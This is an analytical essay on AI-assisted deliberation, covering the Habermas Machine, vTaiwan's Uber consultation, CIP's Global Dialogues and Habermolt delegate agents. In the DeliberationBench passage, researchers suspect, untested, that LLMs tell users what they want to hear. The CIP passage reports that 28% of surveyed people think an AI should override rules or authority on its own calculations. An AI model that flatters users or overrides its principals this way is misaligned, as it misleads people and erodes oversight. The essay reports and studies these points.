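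The LLMs did not significantly increase agreement, which was already high without them. Participants still preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive, though members' shares of the conversation became no more equal. The LLMs also affected where the money went. Groups gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with one style of facilitator than with none, and 3.8 points less with another. After reading the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues suggested that the facilitators had made unusual proposals more prominent by repeating them in summaries. They had not planned this analysis, and dividing a charity budget is much less contentious than debating immigration. But the study shows that people can like an AI mediator that has not improved their discussion, which is a reason for caution about the 56%.

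*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compared private conversations with an LLM to deliberative polls, a method Fishkin developed. In these polls, researchers survey a random sample, give participants balanced briefings, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question experts, then survey them again. Hewitt and colleagues recruited 4,088 Americans and covered 65 proposals from earlier polls. Three quarters discussed some of the proposals with one of six LLMs, while the rest talked to an LLM about travel.

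The policy conversations tended to move opinions in the same direction as the polls had. The polls had also narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a 0-to-10 scale, but the LLM conversations did not. Hewitt and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that LLMs tell users what they want to hear more than political opponents do. Another possibility is that the gap narrows only when people encounter the other side's views, in person or through a group statement. Nobody in these conversations heard from other participants, so the result does not contradict the convergence that Tessler and colleagues found.

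### Whether this is deliberation

Tessler and colleagues named the system after Habermas because, they wrote, he proposed that agreement will emerge when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions. Palomo Hernández (2025) argues in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that they misunderstood him. Habermas thought that people who argue sincerely must be open to agreeing, since otherwise they are only trying to get their way, but that their discussion need not end in agreement. In 2022 he called consensus "unattainable". He also thought any outcome must remain open to challenge, whereas every round with the Habermas Machine ends with a winning statement.

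In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Volpe (2025) thinks AI can benefit deliberation but questions the kind of agreement a consensus generator produces. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), he argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in communicating with one another.

Habermas, who died in 2026, also objected. In an April 2025 *Süddeutsche Zeitung* article, summarised in the blog post *Habermas distances himself from Google's “Habermas Machine”* (2025), he said that DeepMind was apparently using his name for promotion and that the researchers had misunderstood his theory. The European Cultural Foundation's *The Public Thinker and the Private Platform* (2025) adds that he had not approved the name. DeepMind responded that it did not intend to use the name for any future project or service.

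In their follow-up, Tessler and colleagues reply that common ground need not mean a single shared opinion. It can include points that people accept for the purposes of a conversation, and a statement can record both where the group agrees and where it disagrees. They also treat the statements as proposals that people may reject, not as binding policies. This answers part of the objection, but the reward model was trained on people's rankings of statements by how much they agreed with them. A draft that sets out a disagreement will therefore reach participants only if the model predicts they will prefer it to one that smooths the disagreement over.

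The complaint that participants never argue with one another is harder to answer. Palomo Hernández points out that their main tasks are only to write twice and rank twice. (A later system, *Habermolt* (2026), has AI agents write and rank the statements for participants.) In BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, compares participants to people in isolated pods. He thinks disagreements and emotional reactions help people understand what their opponents value, and he criticises the experiments for not measuring trust, respect or empathy.

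Tessler and colleagues acknowledge this loss but say that people may speak more frankly when nobody else is watching, and that participants often reported learning about other views. They say experiments should settle whether a good proposal requires trust between the people who make it. They add that face-to-face meetings leave out most of the people a decision affects.

These are real advantages, especially for people who would keep quiet in a face-to-face discussion. But participants see one another's reasons only if the model includes them in a statement, and they cannot ask the person who gave a reason what they meant. The process is therefore deliberation only in a thin sense, and it falls short of Habermas's standard because people cannot test one another's arguments.

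Sætra also fears that people will examine a statement less critically if they think AI is neutral. The charity experiment gives this some support, since participants trusted the process more in the conditions where the LLM influenced the outcome.

Palomo Hernández also objects that the machine satisfies people's preferences without helping people examine them. He wrongly describes the machine as choosing the statement with the highest average predicted agreement, which was the method of a 2022 predecessor. His objection still holds, because the Schulze method that the machine uses also takes preferences as they are. Tessler and colleagues can reply that people did change their opinions. But Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, notes that members of a group can reach the same conclusion without any shared reasoning.

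Flechtner recommends a measure that can tell the difference, the Deliberative Reason Index. Before and after a discussion, participants rate a list of considerations and rank several policies. For each pair of people, researchers calculate one correlation for the considerations and another for the policies. The index is

1 − 2 × (average difference between the two correlations, ignoring its sign)

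Two people whose views on the considerations correlate at 0.8 but whose policy rankings correlate at 0.2 score 1 − 2 × 0.6 = −0.2. They score 1 if both correlations are 0.8, and also if both are −0.8, because they then disagree about the policies as much as about the considerations. Continuing to disagree therefore doesn't by itself lower the score.

Flechtner used the index on groups of LLMs that deliberated with one another and found only small gains. That result has little bearing on an LLM that drafts text from people's opinions. Measuring the index in people before and after they use the Habermas Machine would be a much better test of whether they had reasoned together.

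Palomo Hernández also criticises how the researchers chose the questions. They wrote 175 examples, used Chinchilla to generate 10,000 questions from them, and then removed unsuitable ones, including those likely to provoke offensive comments. He believes that a political community should decide for itself what to discuss. This is a fair criticism of the experiments, but he accepts that participants could choose their own questions and still use the machine.

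### From five people to a thousand

Tessler and colleagues tested groups of no more than five, although their case for the machine rests largely on scale. In 2024 they pointed out that newer LLMs could take in a thousand opinions at once. They are more cautious in their follow-up, because a statement based on that many opinions is hard to check and the LLM might have invented some of the views in it. In a large group, a system designed to get the widest endorsement might also produce short, bland statements.

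One remedy they suggest is to have another LLM criticise the drafts, and the other is to nest small groups. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and each table would produce a statement. The machine would then look for common ground among the tables in each of ten clusters, and finally among the clusters. This would make 111 statements (100 + 10 + 1). Each would draw on only ten texts, so participants could inspect every step.

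Nesting shares a weakness with indirect elections. If a simple majority prevailed at every level, a view could win with the support of only 216 people out of 1,000, made up of six people at each of six tables in each of six clusters. Group statements can combine several views instead of adopting only the majority's. But if a table's statement leaves out a minority's view, that view will also be missing from the next level unless another table includes it. Tessler and colleagues present nesting as an idea that still needs testing.

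Tessler and colleagues also note that the machine relies on people being sincere. Participants in the experiments had little reason to be insincere, since no policy depended on the result. If one did, someone who knew how the machine responds to critiques could exaggerate an objection to pull the statement their way. Tessler and colleagues want researchers to study such tactics before anyone uses the system for real decisions.

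## Who acts on the results, and what is left for citizens to do

Taiwan has used Polis to help make real decisions. In spring 2014, students and activists in what became known as the Sunflower Movement occupied the country's legislature for more than three weeks to stop a trade agreement with China. Members of g0v, a community of civic programmers, broadcast and documented the protest. The speaker of the legislature accepted the protesters' demand for a review procedure, and the government later invited activists to build a better way of consulting the public. The result was vTaiwan, which combines online discussion with face-to-face meetings.

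g0v's *vTaiwan project (info) page* lists four stages: proposal, opinion, reflection and legislation. According to Participedia, an online catalogue of participation projects, an issue normally needs the government's backing before vTaiwan will support it. Staff at a government-affiliated law institute then rewrite the proposals without jargon. People give their opinions online, officials discuss the results with the interested parties, and the government decides whether to draft a rule.

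### The Uber consultation

At first, vTaiwan brought all the domestic parties to a dispute into one working group. Tang said this did not work for Uber, so in July 2015 the organisers turned to Polis. They asked whether UberX, the company's service using private cars, had to obey the same laws as taxi and car-rental firms. On its *UberX 自用車載客* page, vTaiwan told participants to begin each statement with "I feel" and explained that the aim was to find the different groups and what they had in common, not to count supporters.

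Over about a month, 1,737 people cast 47,539 votes on 196 statements, or about 27 votes each. (The g0v page gives a figure of more than 4,000 participants, perhaps because it includes people who looked but did not vote.)

MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018) gives the usual account of what happened. Within days, participants had split into a pro-Uber group and an anti-Uber group about twice as large. Members of both groups then looked for statements that would win votes from the other side, and seven statements ended up with almost universal approval. These included calls for a fair regulatory regime, for the registration of private passenger vehicles, and for drivers to be allowed to work with several fleets.

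In *Sorting a Public*, Moats and Tseng reconstructed the consultation day by day and found a more complicated story. The software divided participants into four groups on the first day of voting, three on the second and two on the third. But many people in the "anti-Uber" group liked the cheap rides and flexible work, and many in the "pro-Uber" group wanted Uber to buy insurance and follow local rules. Moats and Tseng think the "anti-Uber" group really opposed legalising Uber in its existing form.

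Participants also found ways around the ban on replies. They posted waves of statements that seemed to answer earlier ones. Praise for Uber's low prices, for example, led to a complaint that its fares were hard to understand. Some tried to change what the debate was about. One wrote that Uber was an online platform like any other e-commerce site, a classification that would have put it under lighter rules.

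A moderator soon added the opposite view, that Uber was a service business. Moderators had also written the first ten statements, and they deleted or reworded many that participants sent in. They deleted several long complaints that the government had ordered Uber to stop and then failed to enforce the order. A shorter version, which a moderator probably wrote, said that the government should suspend Uber and that citizens did not need to give their opinions on it. By the end, this version had more disagree votes than any other statement.

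Moats and Tseng suspect that showing participants two camps deepened the division between them. The software had sorted participants into two groups slightly before the statements turned into simple praise and criticism of Uber. They accept that this timing does not prove it, since the votes may already have been moving that way. Their own map also leaves out disagree votes, so it may make participants look less divided than they were. The organisers had also asked a yes-or-no question, which would encourage two camps whatever software they used.

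On 27 August, officials from three ministries met Uber, taxi companies and academics, while almost a hundred people watched online. According to the transcript on archive.tw (2015), Tang presented six joint recommendations and said that some of them contradicted one another. The list was broad enough for both the transport ministry and Uber to find support in it. The ministry's representative argued that Uber was running a taxi business, because it set the prices and assigned the drivers, and that Taiwan already had laws for such businesses. Uber's representative picked out statements that both groups supported and argued that the public wanted a new law.

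Tang later summed up the consensus as requiring Uber to pay taxes, display its registration and provide insurance. The government also created a new category of taxi. As Tang described it, any company could apply to run these taxis, which were not painted yellow and were booked through an app. Fares could rise at busy times but could not fall below the metered fare. In an April 2019 meeting recorded on archive.tw, Tang said this category came out of the 2015 consultation.

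It did not end the dispute. A commentator in the Taipei Times (2016) objected that the new taxis still needed special commercial vehicles and drivers, which lost the advantage of sharing private cars. Uber began working through car-rental companies instead, and in February 2019 the transport ministry proposed rules to separate rental cars from taxis. Another commentator in the Taipei Times (2019) wrote that the unstated purpose was to exclude Uber. Drivers protested in the streets. Uber complained in *Service Continues* that the ministry had shut the company, drivers and passengers out of the consultation, although Focus Taiwan's *Cabinet acknowledges AIT comments on rental car draft amendment* (2019) reported that the cabinet welcomed comments from everyone. Uber eventually registered as a taxi fleet and, according to Tang, never undercuts the meter.

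The consultation influenced the law, since it helped to create the category that Uber ended up in. But this took about four years, and the government also had to use ordinary regulation against Uber, which had not accepted the outcome.

### How often the government acted

Supporters often say that 80% of vTaiwan's cases led to government action, a figure that comes from vTaiwan's own community. According to the g0v page, there had been 26 cases by February 2018, and 80% had led to "some decisive government action". MIT Technology Review found almost the same claim on vTaiwan's website that August. *Plurality*'s chapter *The Life of a Digital Democracy* makes the stronger claim that 80% of 28 cases "led to legislative action". None of these sources lists all the successful cases (about 21 of the first 26) or defines what counts as action.

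The number of vTaiwan cases that led to government action depends on whether action has to mean a new law. In March 2016, about 450 people used vTaiwan to work out rules for selling alcohol online, on which merchants and child-safety groups had been deadlocked. They agreed that customers should pay by credit card and collect their purchases from convenience stores, where staff could keep alcohol from children. By late April the government had sent parliament a draft bill, which could reasonably count as action. Then a new administration took office and withdrew all pending bills, and this one never became law.

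A high success rate is also easier to reach when the government has to back an issue before the process starts. After 2016, the government used vTaiwan only for questions about the digital economy. Chia-liang Kao, a founder of g0v, argued that it should have tried the process on pensions and labour law, which mattered to many more people.

The government also did not have to follow the results. Jason Hsu, an opposition legislator who had helped set up vTaiwan, called it "a tiger without teeth". The Computational Democracy Project, which develops Polis, says in *vTaiwan* that staff from the relevant agencies must take part. Even if they do, they can still ignore what people say there.

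The government's own platform, Join, goes a little further. If a petition gets more than 5,000 signatures, an agency that has agreed to take part must explain point by point why it accepts or rejects the proposal. The government does not have to agree, but petitioners can see its reasons. Join also covers subjects such as hospitals and school hours, and roughly half of Taiwan's population has used it.

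vTaiwan itself has become less active. Weyl and Tang write that participation fell when the COVID-19 pandemic stopped face-to-face meetings. They also blame the amount of volunteer work, the narrow range of topics and the lack of any duty on the government to respond. In a March 2024 discussion archived by g0v (2024), a volunteer asked whether the community should help to revise a draft of the book that described "a relative decline of the platform recently". The published chapter uses the milder word "downturn". The volunteers were still holding regular meetings at the time, and they planned to discuss rules for AI that year.

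### Putting the public's views to AI companies

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) wants AI companies, as well as governments, to act on what the public says. In 2023 it worked with Anthropic on Collective Constitutional AI, in which about 1,000 Americans used Polis to propose and vote on principles for an AI model to follow. Anthropic then trained a model on the result.

The Collective Intelligence Project's (CIP) main project now is Global Dialogues. CIP's *Democracy and AI* (2025) reports that more than 10,000 people in over 70 countries took part in six rounds during 2025. CIP calls this the most representative picture of what people want from AI. However, that is about 1,700 people per round, and if each round covered all 70 countries, the average country would have had about 24 participants per round. That may be enough to compare large regions, but it is far too few to show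 what people in a particular country think.

*Global Dialogues* describes how the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) recruits people through Prolific, a website that pays them to take part in research. Participants spend 15 to 60 minutes on Remesh, an online discussion platform, answering questions and looking for points of agreement. CIP says the process exposes people to disagreement and trade-offs, so it has some elements of deliberation. But the results that CIP highlights are survey results. For example, 28% of participants thought an AI system should go against rules or people in authority when its own calculations favoured a different course. Readers cannot tell from this figure whether anyone heard a good argument against the idea or changed their mind. Participants also make no collective decision, unlike the members of a citizens' assembly.

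CIP reports that Meta, the AI company Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes used the findings to "stress-test assumptions and shape evaluation agendas". It does not name a product or policy that any of them changed as a result. Some partners promise in advance to take the public's views into account, but that is hard to check unless they later explain what they did.

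Another CIP project, Weval, turns public priorities into tests for AI models. In 2025, about 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives discussed what would make an AI system politically biased. The process produced 400 test prompts and 107 criteria for judging the answers, and CIP reports over 70% agreement across the political groups. Anyone could run these tests on a new model and publish the results, which might embarrass a company into making changes. CIP says that Weval's tests influenced how companies tuned and released their models in 2025, but again it gives no example.

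### Bypassing parties and unions

Some political theorists think this approach mistakes a political problem for a technical one, an error they call technological solutionism. Designers ask how to make deliberation larger, faster or less biased, but these critics think the approach's main weakness is that it treats citizens as separate individuals. Parties, unions and social movements let people with little power act together and keep up pressure after a consultation ends, while someone who votes on statements at home has no group to act with afterwards. The critics add that a few large companies own most AI and can use public consultations to look democratic without giving up any control.

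Moats and Tseng recount an example from Denmark that supports the first part of this argument. Researchers helped a local authority use a Facebook page to gather views on the future of its schools. They asked people to add hashtags to their posts and mapped which hashtags appeared together. Unionised teachers filled the page with messages challenging the consultation itself but did not join in with the hashtags. On the map, their protest appeared as one small topic among many requests for better local services.

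vTaiwan's history is a partial answer. It grew out of a protest movement, and the chairman of a taxi association sat at the table with the ministries when they discussed Uber. So consultation tools can work alongside organised groups. Parties and unions also leave out people who do not belong to them. But the occupation of parliament had forced the government to respond, and vTaiwan could not. Wu Min Hsuan, an activist who took part in the occupation, said that the platform "needs real power".

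The point about ownership is harder to answer because most tools that use LLMs depend on a company's model, although Polis is open-source and a non-profit maintains it. CIP thanks Google's charitable arm for funding and lists Anthropic and OpenAI among its partners. These ties give CIP a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it hopes to influence, though they do not show that its findings are biased.

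In *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) call for governments to invest in "civic AI" that communities would help to shape and that would spread power more widely. They do not address who controls the computing power, which is a large part of the critics' objection.

### What happens to people's skills

Chwalisz and colleagues, who mostly work with the research institute DemocracyNext, are more concerned with how AI affects the people who deliberate. They argue that a citizens' assembly is valuable partly because its members practise seven skills that democracy needs: self-reflection, reasoning, dialogue, vulnerability, collaboration, imagination and facilitation. By vulnerability they mean being willing to share feelings, tolerate conflict and take in other people's experiences.

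The scientist David Krakauer judges a tool by what people can do once it is gone. People who train with an abacus are still better at arithmetic without it, so the abacus strengthens the skill. If people get worse at a task when they lose a tool, the tool was replacing their skill.

Chwalisz and colleagues readily accept AI translation. In Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, a 40-person assembly deliberated in seven languages, and each member received an AI summary in their own language after a facilitator had checked it. The same researchers are much more wary of having AI sort a group's ideas into themes. Facilitators told them that people lose energy when software takes over this work, which one called "the heart of the process". Chwalisz and colleagues class the Habermas Machine as a tool that replaces skills, because its users never meet. By the same reasoning, an AI agent that chairs a discussion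 table, as in the Taipei trial, takes away someone's chance to learn to chair.

These are mostly predictions, and Chwalisz and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not tested many of the tools in this way. They cite an experiment in which people who had used AI for as little as ten minutes did worse at mathematics and reading comprehension after losing access to it. But those people were working alone, and listening to an opponent is a different skill. Some loss of skill may also be worth accepting. Chwalisz and colleagues ask what to do if a tool produces a better recommendation that participants understand but could not have written themselves, and they do not think there is a single answer.

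*Agora* (Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool meant to teach people to find consensus. The researchers first had an AI interview 90 Americans about the minimum wage and about whether companies should favour domestic workers. Users write a policy on one of these topics, and an LLM predicts how strongly each of the 90 would support it. They can click on a person to hear about a minute of their interview, then revise the policy and see how the predictions change. The predictions were right 82% of the time when the researchers checked them against what the interviewees had said beforehand.

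In the experiment, 44 university students tried to write policies with the highest predicted support. Some used the full version, while others saw how support was distributed but could not hear anyone explain why. Students with the full version rated their understanding of others more highly (5.60 against 4.72 on average). Their policies also acknowledged opposing views more often (0.59 against 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1). The other survey measures, including problem-solving and how far students had weighed the issue in their own minds, did not differ significantly between the groups.

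Both groups ended with about the same predicted support, roughly 70% to 75%. One student who could not hear the interviews described winning support by adding words that would "mask the meaning of the statement itself". High agreement can therefore come from vague wording as well as from understanding.

The experiment does not show that Agora builds a lasting skill. The students wrote their policies while using the tool and filled in the survey soon afterwards. Those who had just heard other people's reasons would find it easier to mention those reasons. To apply Krakauer's test, researchers would have to take the tool away and see whether its users did better in a later discussion with real people.

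*Habermolt* lets people delegate deliberation to an AI agent. The agent interviews its user, keeps notes on the user's views and joins discussions while the user is away. It writes an opinion, ranks the proposed group statements and may write one of its own. The user can correct any of this later. By May 2026, the site had 159 agents and had hosted 140 deliberations.

Few users checked what their agents had said. Of 91 people whose agents ran on the site and had submitted an opinion, only eight revised one. The others may have been satisfied, but the agents do not always seem to have represented them well. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes were more alike than those they wrote after interviewing the user about the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. Longer notes did not make an agent's opinions more distinctive. However, the comparison between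 notes and interviews included only 33 interview-based opinions, and the people interviewed may have had more varied views to begin with.

The winning statements were also vague. Two LLMs rated how easily a policymaker could act on them, on a scale from 1 to 5, and gave average scores of 2.2 and 1.5, where 2 meant a general direction without specifics. The developers found that agents tended not to recognise more specific statements as their own. This would be a problem for any government that wanted to turn such a statement into a rule.

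Nobody has measured whether Habermolt changes its users' skills or opinions. Some people may reconsider after reading a winning statement, but the site cannot distinguish users who edit an opinion because they changed their mind from those correcting the agent's mistake. Users usually have not heard anyone's reasons, and when they haven't, they are not deliberating themselves, though their agents may be.

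Handing the work to an agent might appeal to people who have no time to take part, but others may avoid any process that uses AI. Chwalisz and colleagues point to a growing backlash against AI, especially in Europe and North America, and warn that using it where distrust is high could damage trust in the whole process. They compare it to electronic voting, which is technically possible but distrusted by many people. In Global Dialogues, 58% of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than their local representatives. But these participants had signed up for paid research online, so their answers are weak evidence of how many other people would avoid a process that uses AI.
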